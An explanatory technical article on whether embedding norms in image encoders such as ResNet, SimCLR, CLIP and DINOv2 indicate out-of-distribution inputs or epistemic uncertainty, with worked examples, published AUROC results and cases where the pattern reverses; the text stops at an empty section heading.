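# Embedding norm as an uncertainty signal in neural networks

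## What is an embedding norm, and how could it show uncertainty?

An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent an input, such as a photograph or a sentence. The list can be treated as a vector with a direction and a length, and the length is the embedding norm. Image search, face recognition and the matching of pictures to captions mostly rely on direction, treating two inputs as similar when their embeddings point the same way. But researchers have noticed since at least 2018 that inputs resembling the training data tend to have larger norms than unfamiliar inputs. If this pattern is reliable, the norm can be used to detect, with little extra computation, when an input is outside what the network has learned.

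### Norm and direction

An encoder is a network that computes embeddings. Two common designs for images are the residual network (ResNet) and the vision transformer (ViT). A ResNet passes the picture through a long stack of learned filters. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to more complex patterns such as fur or wheels. The stack ends in a grid that records how strongly each filter responded at each place. A pooling step then reduces the grid to one number per filter, often the average over all places. ResNet-50, a standard size, ends with 2,048 such numbers. A ViT cuts the picture into square patches, computes a vector for each, mixes information between them over many layers, and also ends with a single vector. "Feature" is a loose term for any pattern an encoder has learned to respond to.

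Write z for the embedding and z₁, …, z_d for its coordinates. Its norm is

||z|| = √(z₁² + … + z_d²),

which is also its distance from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. Dividing z by its norm gives its direction, a vector of length one. Take the two-dimensional embedding (3, 4). Its norm is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). Now take the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its norm is 1, and its direction is (0.6, 0.8) again. The two embeddings point exactly the same way, and one lies five times as far from the origin as the other.

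Normalising an embedding keeps its direction and discards its norm. In 2,048 dimensions, this removes only one degree of freedom out of 2,048. Whether that loss matters depends on how the rest of the system uses the embedding.

### From embedding to class probabilities

The simplest thing to put on top of an encoder is a linear classifier. It holds one weight vector w for each class and scores a class by the dot product w · z, usually plus a constant that the example below leaves out. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

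p(class k) = exp(wₖ · z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z).

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat with weight vector (1, 0) and dog with (0, 1). The embedding (3, 4) has logits 3 and 4, so the probabilities are 27% cat and 73% dog. The embedding (0.6, 0.8) has logits 0.6 and 0.8, so the probabilities are 45% cat and 55% dog. The classifier predicts dog both times, but with less confidence for the shorter embedding.

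Class entropy measures this lack of emphasis. It is −Σ p log₂ p over the predicted probabilities, and is largest when they are all equal. With two classes, the maximum is 1 bit. In the example, the long embedding has a class entropy of 0.84 bits and the short one has 0.99 bits.

In an ordinary classifier, the embedding norm is related to confidence because of how the classifier is trained. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, and that probability depends directly on the norm.

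### Contrastive training

Many widely used encoders learn without class labels, and the norm's role is different in them. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained one such encoder, SimCLR, on photographs alone. Their method makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two copies of one image form a positive pair, and the copies of all the other images in the batch serve as negatives for both. In a batch of 8,192 images, each copy has 16,382 negatives. Training adjusts the encoder so that positives are similar and negatives dissimilar.

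"Similar" here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (||u|| ||v||).

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The usual loss built on it is InfoNCE. For an embedding z with positive partner z⁺ and negatives n₁, …, n_K, it reads

L = −log ( exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σₖ exp(cos(z, nₖ)/τ) ] ).

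This is a softmax again, with candidate partners in place of classes. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the loss and described it as the cross-entropy of picking out the one positive sample from the set.

A cosine-based InfoNCE loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, not on their norms. Suppose z is (3, 4), its positive partner is (4, 3), and its only negative is (−4, 3). The cosines are 0.96 and 0, and at temperature τ = 0.5 the loss is 0.137. Replacing z with (0.6, 0.8) or (300, 400) changes its norm but leaves the loss at 0.137. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) prove in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* that multiplying each embedding by a different positive factor leaves this loss exactly the same for every batch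 and every temperature. When they applied random factors to one batch, the standard deviation of the norms rose from 0.67 to 140.4, while the loss stayed at 35.766749.

The cosine, not InfoNCE itself, makes the loss independent of embedding length. Van den Oord and colleagues defined InfoNCE with a general scoring function, which could be a plain dot product. The cosine has since become a common choice, and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) includes it in the definition of the loss. One practical reason to prefer the cosine is that it can produce more useful embeddings. When Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR without normalisation, the network correctly identified about 92% of positives, against 88% with normalisation. But a linear classifier on its embeddings reached 57% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, against 64% with normalisation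 and a well-chosen temperature.

SimCLR does not apply its loss directly to the encoder's output. A small extra network, the projection head, first maps the encoder's 2,048 numbers to 128, and users discard this head after training. The loss is strictly independent of the norm of the 128-number vector, but the norm that people later measure may be that of the 2,048-number vector. Chen and colleagues define the head as two matrices with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) between them. Scaling the input to this head scales its output by the same factor, so the loss is also independent of the norm of the 2,048-number vector. This would no longer hold if the head added constants.

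### Familiar inputs, and two kinds of uncertainty

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For an encoder trained on ImageNet, an ImageNet photograph held back from training is in-distribution, and a picture from an online shop's product catalogue is OOD. OOD images can still resemble the training images. For example, a specialist collection of bird photographs is OOD for this encoder, even though ImageNet contains many birds.

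Researchers usually measure how well a score separates the two groups with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two familiar images have norms 10 and 7, and two unfamiliar ones have norms 8 and 5. The unfamiliar image has the smaller norm in three of the four possible pairs, so treating a smaller norm as a sign of unfamiliarity gives an AUROC of 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it suits norms, because researchers don't know in advance what counts as a small one.

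Unfamiliar input is only one reason for a network to be uncertain. Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself and remains however much the network learns. Kirchhof, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning*, give the example of a bird whose identifying markings are hidden by branches, which more training can't reveal. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A network that has only seen cats and dogs has no basis for classifying a heron, however sharp the photograph, but training on herons would fix that. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that people in machine learning usually locate epistemic uncertainty in the network's parameters, which could be estimated more precisely with more training data.

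These definitions are not firm. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, starts from the field's most-cited definition, Kendall and Gal's, which describes epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Young then constructs a case where no amount of further data from the training source reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from elsewhere removes it. The heron is similar, since training on another million cats and dogs would not help. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also move, according to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). Two classes that overlap on one measurement may become separable when a second is added, though the model then needs more data to fit. Uncertainty that was aleatoric has then become epistemic.

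ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists several competing schools, including one with a looser definition that equates epistemic uncertainty with distance from the training examples. Under that definition, any score that reliably detects OOD inputs is close to being a measure of epistemic uncertainty. More evidence would be needed to show this under the other schools' definitions.

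### The claim

The best-known statement of the idea that the norm shows this kind of uncertainty is in Appendix C.4 of *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark for uncertainty estimates that are meant to carry over to new datasets. The team trained eleven kinds of model on ImageNet and, in a side experiment, tested how well each model's uncertainty score distinguished ImageNet images from images of birds, cars and shop products. InfoNCE models have no uncertainty score of their own, so the team used the inverse of the embedding norm. It did well, and so did the class entropy of ordinary classifiers. Their explanation was that "ResNets and ViTs embed inputs with less known features closer to the origin". They added that this was "no trained behaviour" in the InfoNCE models, because those models train only on normalised embeddings.

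That short passage contains three separate propositions, and they can come apart.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) images tend to have smaller embedding norms. The AUROC for the InfoNCE models was 0.73, so there are many exceptions.

One proposed cause is that an image with few of the features the encoder has learned should trigger only weak responses, giving an embedding with small coordinates, near the origin. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the same idea to classifiers, where an embedding near the origin leads to nearly equal class probabilities and therefore high class entropy. They present all this as an intuitive explanation, and the appendix has no experiment that isolates it from other possible causes.

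The paper interprets the norm as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty because the norm passed a test of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which the paper takes to be a test of epistemic uncertainty. Detecting OOD images only requires a score that is higher for unfamiliar data in general. The paper's main benchmark instead requires the score to rank the images within an unfamiliar dataset by how likely the model is to get each one wrong. That ranking depends more on how ambiguous the individual images are, and the InfoNCE norm did poorly at it.

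The observation could hold even if the proposed cause is wrong. If the shop products had short embeddings merely because they were photographed against blank backgrounds, the norms would still separate the datasets, but not because of how much the encoder had learned about the products. The interpretation could also fail when the proposed cause is correct. A badly blurred photograph of a spaniel may activate few learned features, even in a network trained on thousands of spaniels. If its embedding is short for that reason, the norm reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

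The part about normalised embeddings is the oddest, and earlier papers had reported it too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) found smaller norms for misclassified and OOD inputs in networks trained on cosine distance. Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises-Fisher Loss*, compared the ordinary softmax classifier above with one that replaces the dot products by cosines, so that the norm has no effect on its probabilities. They measured how well the norm separated each classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, the AUROC was 0.66 for the ordinary classifier and 0.84 for the cosine one. The cosine classifier did as well or better on the three other datasets, so the norm was, if anything, more informative when training did not use it. By 2022, Kirchhof and colleagues had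 built the norm into a loss as a measure of certainty. But Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, found no theoretical explanation in the earlier work for what they called an "apparent contradiction". An InfoNCE encoder could make the heron's embedding ten times as long as the spaniel's, or a tenth as long, and have exactly the same loss, so something other than the value of the loss must make the heron's shorter.

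## How reliably do unfamiliar inputs have smaller norms?

Published results for the norm as a detector of unfamiliar inputs range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The AUROC was 0.99 when a network trained on small photographs was shown pictures of house numbers. It was 0.73 in the ImageNet experiment behind the best-known version of the claim. For CLIP, a widely used encoder, it was 0.23 when enlarged thumbnails counted as the familiar images. Much of this spread seems to come from what each team counted as familiar.

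### ImageNet against birds, cars and shop products

Kirchhof and colleagues tested how well an uncertainty score could distinguish ImageNet images from those in three collections often used to test whether embeddings carry over to new data: CUB (photographs of 200 bird species), Cars (196 types of car) and Stanford Online Products (pictures from online shops). They compared each collection with an equal number of ImageNet images, then averaged the AUROCs over the three collections and over models from three random seeds. For the InfoNCE models, where the score was the inverse of the norm, the average was 0.73.

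The 0.73 average may hide large differences. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and several classes of car, so an ImageNet encoder has already learned many features of both. The norm probably works less well on birds than on shop products, but the average doesn't show whether it does.

The same test covered ten other kinds of model. Those that used class entropy as their score also separated the groups well, including the ordinary classifier, two more elaborate classifiers called SNGP and HET-XL, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten classifier heads. MCDropout, which averages several predictions made with random units switched off, did well with the ViT but not with the ResNet.

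Models with a component built specifically to estimate uncertainty did worse. One of them, Losspred, has a small extra network that predicts the classifier's loss on each image. Others, such as MCInfoNCE, predict how widely an embedding should spread around its central position. Losspred and MCInfoNCE did worse here because they were trained for a different task, not because they were trained poorly, since they were the two best methods in the paper's main benchmark.

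The team had also tuned every model's settings for that main benchmark and reused the same models for this test. The norm's AUROC might have been higher than 0.73 if they had tuned the settings to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

### A possible inheritance from supervised training

To save computing time, Kirchhof and colleagues started each of these models from "a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet", meaning a saved copy of a trained network's weights, and trained it for 32 epochs, or passes through the training data. The saved network was probably a supervised classifier, though the quoted description doesn't specify this. The team's code builds on timm, a public library of image models, and most of the standard ImageNet checkpoints there come from training with labels.

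A longer embedding lowers a classifier's loss on images it already gets right, so supervised training could have given ImageNet images long embeddings before the InfoNCE training began. InfoNCE would have changed the directions of the embeddings, but nothing in its loss would have evened out their norms. In that case, the smaller norms of bird and shop-product images would be trained behaviour left over from supervised training.

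There is evidence that supervised ImageNet classifiers respond more weakly to unfamiliar images. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, examined the grid of responses that each filter produces just before pooling. For each filter, they computed the grid's mean, maximum and standard deviation, and averaged each statistic over all the test images. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with texture photographs as the unfamiliar set. For most filters, all three statistics were higher for ImageNet images than for textures. They report the same trend for other architectures and datasets.

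These statistics are closely related to the norm. When a ResNet-50 uses average pooling, the mean responses are the coordinates of its embedding. They can't be negative, so if most of them are smaller, the norm will usually be smaller too.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar images was wider for the maximum than for the mean. This matters for interpreting the 0.73 because the ResNet-50s of Kirchhof and colleagues used max pooling, which keeps the strongest response of each filter. A standard ResNet-50 uses average pooling, so its norm might separate the same datasets less well, though maxima also vary more from image to image, which could offset their wider gap. Hassan and colleagues replaced means with maxima in SCALE, a strong detector that works from the logits. The AUROC rose from 0.968 to 0.981 on textures but fell slightly, from 0.947 to 0.943, over five unfamiliar datasets together.

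Unfamiliar inputs don't always have smaller norms. Unfamiliar images often produce abnormally large responses in a few filters, even when most responses are weak. The ReAct detector therefore caps every coordinate of the embedding at a fixed value. When Hassan and colleagues added this cap to a logit-based score in their ResNet-50 tests, the score's average AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.924, so the large responses had been causing it to miss some unfamiliar images.

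The norm is especially sensitive to spikes in individual coordinates because it squares each one. A single coordinate of 10 adds as much to the squared norm as a hundred coordinates of 1. An unfamiliar image can therefore have a large norm even when almost every filter responds weakly to it.

The other exception is an architecture, the compact image classifier EfficientNet-B0. Its mean responses to ImageNet photographs and to textures overlapped heavily, although the maxima and standard deviations still separated them. Hassan and colleagues suspect that the means differ less in newer designs because of their smoother activation functions and, in some of them, LayerNorm. A norm computed from average-pooled embeddings would presumably detect unfamiliar inputs poorly in such a network.

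### Encoders that started from scratch

Draganov and colleagues trained encoders from random weights and without labels, so the encoders inherited nothing from a classifier. They followed the default recipes for SimCLR and a related method, SimSiam. SimSiam only makes the embeddings of two altered copies of an image similar, without using negatives. It avoids giving every image the same embedding by sending the training signal through one copy at a time.

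The team trained both kinds of encoder for 512 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and ships. They measured norms on the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and divided every norm by the average for the CIFAR-10 training images. The CIFAR-10 test images had slightly smaller norms than the training images, and the CIFAR-100 images had substantially smaller norms. When the team trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the smaller norms.

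The swap rules out many alternative explanations. If CIFAR-100 photographs had short embeddings because they were darker or emptier than CIFAR-10 photographs, they would have short embeddings whichever dataset the encoder had trained on. Both datasets also consist of 32 by 32 pixel colour images, so size and sharpness can't distinguish the unfamiliar images. The ImageNet experiment had no such swap, so blank backgrounds could still account for some of the short embeddings of shop products.

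So the pattern can arise without a supervised checkpoint, but this does not show how much of the 0.73 came from using one. The CIFAR datasets are far smaller than ImageNet, and Draganov and colleagues measured the norm at a different place, after the projection head in SimCLR and after a similar small network in SimSiam. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the ImageNet experiment with InfoNCE models trained from random weights.

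The CIFAR comparison also relies mainly on average norms, which don't show how often a single unfamiliar image has a larger norm than a familiar one. The closest figures come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018), in which Shalev, Adi and Keshet trained networks with labels but with a loss that ignores the norm. Their networks output a word embedding, a vector that represents a word. For a photograph of a frog, the target is the vector for "frog", and the loss is the cosine distance between the output and the target.

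The full version of the network outputs five vectors for each image, one for each of five different sets of word embeddings. To detect unfamiliar images, the team added up the squared norms of the five outputs and treated a low total as a sign of unfamiliarity. They compared this with a standard method, which takes the highest softmax probability of an ordinary classifier and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. The AUROCs were as follows:

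| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Norm | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (rooms, buildings and other scenes) | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 23 spoken words | 7 other spoken words | 0.87 | 0.83 |

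The speech result is useful for the same reason as the CIFAR swap. The familiar and unfamiliar recordings come from one collection of short spoken commands, and the team held seven words back from training. Differences in how people made the recordings are therefore unlikely to explain the AUROC of 0.87.

The norm did slightly worse than the softmax probability in two cases, both with a network trained on CIFAR-100. Shalev and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the datasets. Their network labelled 56% of LSUN's bedroom images as "bed" and another 18% as "couch", both of which are CIFAR-100 classes. Bedroom images resemble the images of beds the network was trained on, so their norms should not be very small.

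The overlap explanation fits the idea that the norm responds to learned features, but it is incomplete. Overlap should also have made the task harder for the softmax probability, yet that method scored higher on LSUN and CIFAR-10 than on house numbers. Overlap may explain why the norm did worse on these two datasets than on house numbers, but it doesn't explain why the norm no longer outperformed the softmax probability.

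### When the pattern reverses

Many people who use image embeddings download a pretrained encoder, such as CLIP, which learned to match images from the web with their captions, or DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested the norms of both in a comparison of several OOD detectors. They used six image collections: COCO (everyday scenes), CIFAR-100, and sets of pets, flowers, textures and house numbers. They treated one collection as in-distribution, measured how well each score separated it from the others, and averaged the results.

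Their AUROCs for the norm need converting before anyone can compare them with the figures above. The other scores in the comparison include distances from the in-distribution images, which are larger for unfamiliar images, and these distances have AUROCs well above 0.5. So the convention appears to be that a higher score means OOD. Under it, an AUROC above 0.5 for the norm means that OOD images have larger norms, the opposite of the usual claim. The paper's remark that prototypical images have large norms agrees with this reading. Subtracting each figure from 1 gives the AUROC for treating a small norm as the sign of unfamiliarity:

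| Encoder | In-distribution set | AUROC as reported | AUROC if a small norm means unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | COCO | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| DINOv2 | COCO | 0.367 | 0.633 |
| DINOv2 | CIFAR-100 | 0.508 | 0.492 |

With COCO as the familiar set, CLIP's norm detected unfamiliar inputs better than the norms of the ImageNet models did. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, CLIP gave the unfamiliar input the larger norm in about three out of four pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. DINOv2's norm was a weak detector with one of these familiar sets and no better than chance with the other. Its norms barely vary because the model ends in a LayerNorm. Across 5,000 COCO photographs, their standard deviation was 2% of their average, compared with about 5% for CLIP.

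Some of the reversal is arithmetic, because an image's norm depends on the image and the encoder and stays the same whichever collection the user treats as familiar. If a COCO image has a larger norm than a CIFAR-100 image 90% of the time, the norm has an AUROC of 0.9 when COCO is the familiar set and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar one, and 0.1 when they are swapped. The two AUROCs add up to 1 for every pair of collections, so the norm's average AUROC would be 0.5 if each of the six collections took a turn as the familiar set.

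A score that measures distance from the familiar images doesn't have this limit, because it changes when the familiar set changes. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's comparison, one such score reached an AUROC of 0.895 for CLIP with COCO and 0.947 with CIFAR-100.

The arithmetic shows that the norm doesn't depend on which set the user calls familiar, but it doesn't explain why CLIP gives CIFAR-100 images such small norms. A plausible reason is that the norm reflects what is familiar from the encoder's own training data. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many everyday scenes like those in COCO. Images of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged to CLIP's input size, are probably rare there. On this reading, CIFAR-100 is the unfamiliar set for CLIP, even when the user calls it in-distribution. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and the paper does not test it.

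The best support comes from the CIFAR swap, where Draganov and colleagues changed the training data and kept the images the same. The order of the norms reversed, as this reading predicts. Norms within COCO provide weaker support. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured each photograph's cosine distance from its 20 nearest neighbours. In all six encoders they tested, photographs with close neighbours tended to have larger norms, though the correlation between norm and distance ranged from −0.66 to only −0.09. The encoders also agreed little on which photographs had the largest norms, with an average correlation of 0.18. They would probably agree more if the norm measured something in the picture itself, such as brightness or clutter, though random variation in the norms could also lower the agreement.

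Blur could also explain the CLIP result. An enlarged 32-pixel image lacks most of the fine detail that an encoder could respond to, so CLIP may give a blurred cup a short embedding even if cups are common in its training data. CIFAR-100 images are both low in quality and unfamiliar in format, so the reversal can't separate the two explanations. If CIFAR-100 is also unusual for DINOv2, the familiarity explanation predicts some reversal there too, but DINOv2's AUROC was close to 0.5. Because DINOv2's norms vary so little, this is only weak evidence against the familiarity explanation.

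Researchers could test this more directly by counting how many similar images each test image has in the training data and checking whether a higher count goes with a larger norm. This is possible for two of the CLIP-type encoders in the same paper, which were trained on LAION-2B and DataComp, public collections of web images and captions. Researchers could also shrink COCO photographs to 32 pixels and enlarge them again to see how much the loss of detail alone reduces the norm.

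This reversal is a practical risk. A hospital might use CLIP to embed chest X-rays and want to catch stray images that don't belong in the archive. But CLIP was probably trained on far more holiday photos than X-rays. If the familiarity reading is right, a stray holiday photo could have a larger norm than the X-rays, and a rule that flags small norms would miss it. The hospital could check this easily by comparing the norms of its X-rays with those of a few hundred ordinary photographs.

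### Choosing a threshold

An AUROC covers every possible threshold at once, but a user who wants to flag unfamiliar images has to pick one. A simple model shows what 0.73 allows. Suppose that the norms of familiar and unfamiliar images each follow a bell curve, and that both curves have the same width. An AUROC of 0.73 then puts the two averages 0.87 standard deviations apart. Flagging every image whose norm is below some threshold would give these results:

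| Familiar images wrongly flagged | Unfamiliar images correctly flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 22% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 33% | 67% |
| 66% | 90% |

A user who accepts false alarms on only 5% of familiar images would miss 78% of the unfamiliar ones. Real norms need not follow bell curves, but real detectors with similar AUROCs also miss most unfamiliar images. In Hassan and colleagues' main ImageNet comparison, which used five unfamiliar datasets, detectors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 on a dataset missed 62% to 82% of its images at the same 5% false-alarm rate. On one of three other datasets that are harder to tell from ImageNet, a detector in the same AUROC range missed almost 90%.

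The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. If 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, the norm at the 5% setting would correctly flag about 22 of them and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. If half of the 10,000 were unfamiliar, the same threshold would flag 1,090 unfamiliar images and 250 familiar ones, so about four flags in five would be right.

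The norm is much more reliable for whole batches than for single images. Suppose a camera sends 100 images, and the user wants to know whether it has started sending an unfamiliar kind of picture. Averaging 100 independent norms shrinks the random variation to a tenth of a standard deviation, while the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures stays at 0.87 standard deviations. Under the bell-curve model, the batch's average norm would almost always give the right answer.

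To set the threshold, the user needs a sample of familiar images that the encoder did not train on. Training images would make a poor sample, since Draganov and colleagues found that they have slightly larger norms than new images from the same source. A threshold at the 5th percentile of the sample's norms wrongly flags about 5% of familiar images. The threshold applies only to that encoder, because a cosine-based loss doesn't fix the scale of the norms.

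The share of unfamiliar images that the threshold will catch is harder to know, because it depends on which ones turn up. Even a detector with a high AUROC can miss many of them. Ahnouch and Elaachak's distance-based detector for DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.974, but it caught only 61% of the unfamiliar images when they set its threshold to flag 1% of the familiar ones.

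## Why do unrecognised features leave an embedding near the origin?

The usual explanation for small norms is based on how networks compute rather than on what the loss rewards. Many units in a trained network act as feature detectors, which output a large number when a certain pattern is in the picture and roughly zero when it isn't. An unfamiliar picture should trigger few of them, which would explain its short embedding. Three papers from 2022 and 2023 develop this idea and test parts of it.

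### Units as feature detectors

In a ResNet, a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs at each position in the image and adds a constant, the bias. A ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. Suppose one unit responds to fur, and its sums at four positions in a photograph of a spaniel are 8, 10, 6 and −3. The ReLU turns the −3 into 0, and average pooling gives 6. In a photograph of a heron, where one patch of plumage looks a little like fur, the sums are −5, 4, −2 and −1, and the pooled value is 1.

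Now take a network with four such detectors, which it learned from cats and dogs:

| Photograph | Fur | Floppy ear | Pointed ear | Muzzle | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Heron | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

The heron has distinctive features, such as long legs and a crest, but no detector responds to them, so they add nothing to the vector.

The ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, so even the worst mismatch adds nothing to the norm. Without it, a strong mismatch could produce a coordinate of −6, which would lengthen the vector as much as 6 would, because the norm squares each coordinate.

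This argument does not depend on the loss function, so it could apply to a normalised contrastive model as well as to a classifier. But it relies on the assumptions that most units respond to the presence of a pattern and that unfamiliar images contain fewer of those patterns.

### Missing features or new ones?

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) tested both assumptions to find out why a simple method is so good at spotting objects from new categories. The method flags an image if its largest logit is low. They hypothesised that it works mainly by "detecting the absence of familiar features" rather than by detecting anything new. A logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so weak responses tend to lower both the largest logit and the norm.

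In one experiment, researchers trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many coordinates of each image's embedding exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 1, images from the six familiar classes averaged about ten such coordinates, and images from the other four classes averaged about six. The novel images had fewer at every threshold except the very lowest.

That exception fits a finding by Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that familiar images activate fewer units in total than unfamiliar ones. A familiar image therefore seems to produce a few strong responses, and an unfamiliar one many weak ones. For example, ten coordinates of 3 give a norm of 9.5, while thirty of 0.5 give only 2.7.

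Dietterich and Guyer next checked whether the missing responses were to the object or to its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others, including cats and cars. Then they heavily blurred the object in each familiar image and left the background sharp. Any coordinate that fell must have depended at least partly on the object. Some coordinates rose instead, because a unit can also respond to a pattern's absence.

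In the novel image whose largest logit was the lowest of 857, coordinates that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class lowered that logit by 6.2 relative to their average contribution for familiar images. Coordinates that respond to a missing pattern and count against the class lowered it by another 1.1, and the other object-related coordinates lowered it by less than 0.2. Missing responses from the first group also accounted for nearly all the variation among the other novel images. In the novel images with the highest logits, the objects triggered the expected detectors more strongly than familiar objects usually do.

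The blurred images also show a limit of the method. The AUROC for telling familiar objects from novel ones was 0.67 when the familiar objects were sharp, but fell to 0.54 when they were blurred. A weak response indicates that learned features are missing from an image, but they could be missing because the object is novel or because the image is blurred.

In a further experiment, Dietterich and Guyer trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 classes, either alone or with 80 extra classes, and tested them on ten classes that neither version had trained on. The result could easily have contradicted the hypothesis, because training on extra classes gives a network more detectors, and some of them might respond to novel objects and hide their novelty. Novel images still produced fewer strong responses, and the AUROC of the largest logit rose from 0.757 to 0.886 with the extra classes.

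If novel images instead produced embeddings far from the familiar ones, a distance measure should detect them. Dietterich and Guyer tried the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average, allowing for how much familiar embeddings vary in each direction. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.63 in five comparisons, while the largest logit's was between 0.73 and 0.88. Short embeddings may partly explain its poor performance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that when the norms of unfamiliar embeddings were halved, the Mahalanobis rule classified all of them as familiar.

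In large encoders, by contrast, the Mahalanobis distance detects unfamiliar images well. Ahnouch and Elaachak split this distance into a part along the encoder's leading directions, where familiar embeddings vary most, and a part along all the others. In DINOv2, unfamiliar images had a smaller leading part than familiar ones, as the Familiarity Hypothesis would suggest. But they had a larger part along the other directions, which DINOv2 otherwise uses little. This part alone reached an AUROC of 0.97 with COCO as the familiar set and 0.92 with CIFAR-100. So the Familiarity Hypothesis describes small classifiers better than it describes DINOv2.

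### The norm as a hidden classifier's confidence

Park and colleagues explain the norm as the confidence of a classifier hidden in the layer. Their theorem concerns the l1 norm, the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. In a ReLU network without biases, each final logit is a weighted sum of a layer's outputs, though the weights depend on which later units the input activates. They build the hidden classifier by replacing every positive weight with 1 and every other weight with −1.

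Suppose this assigns the weights (1, 1, −1, 1) for dog and (1, −1, 1, 1) for cat to the four detectors above. The spaniel then scores 6 + 3 − 0 + 2 = 11 for dog and 6 − 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 for cat. Its l1 norm is 11, the same as its dog score. The heron scores 2 for both classes, and its l1 norm is also 2.

No class can score higher than the l1 norm, which is the sum of every output, and a class reaches this maximum when all the active units have weight 1 for it. Park and colleagues prove that the l1 norm equals the highest hidden score if training has matched each class's weights to the units that its images activate. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between the l1 norm and the highest hidden score shrank during training.

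The theorem does not explain why unfamiliar inputs should score low. For that, Park and colleagues rely on earlier theory about classifier confidence, which holds only under certain conditions. The feature-detector account gives a more concrete reason. The norm adds up the activations of all the units, so it is small when an input activates few of them strongly.

The l1 norm can also rank images differently from the Euclidean norm. The embedding (2, 2, 2, 2) has an l1 norm of 8 and a Euclidean norm of 4, while both norms of (5, 0, 0, 0) are 5. The theorem therefore only loosely supports using the Euclidean norm.

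Their most useful experiment varies the training task. They trained five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a loss that used only the directions of the output embeddings. The networks differed in how the team labelled the photographs and whether it also used altered copies of them. The team then measured the l1 norm in the last hidden layer:

| Labels | Larger norms for training images than for unfamiliar ones? | Does this carry over to new familiar images? |
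|---|---|---|
| Real classes | Yes | Yes |
| One label per image, shared with its altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| One label per image, no altered copies | Yes | No |
| Two labels, assigned at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | No |

The network with a single label had the same architecture and photographs as the others, but its norms did not separate the two groups. Nearly all images activated the same units in that network. This suggests that ReLU units are not enough unless the training task also makes different images activate different units.

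The network trained on random labels produced larger norms for the images it had memorised but not for new images of the same kind, so a large norm can mean only that the network has memorised an image. The pattern can extend to new images only if the images that share a label have something in common. Altered copies of a photograph do, which suggests that the pattern could extend to new images in contrastive encoders such as SimCLR, because they train on such copies.

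### How signals shrink from layer to layer

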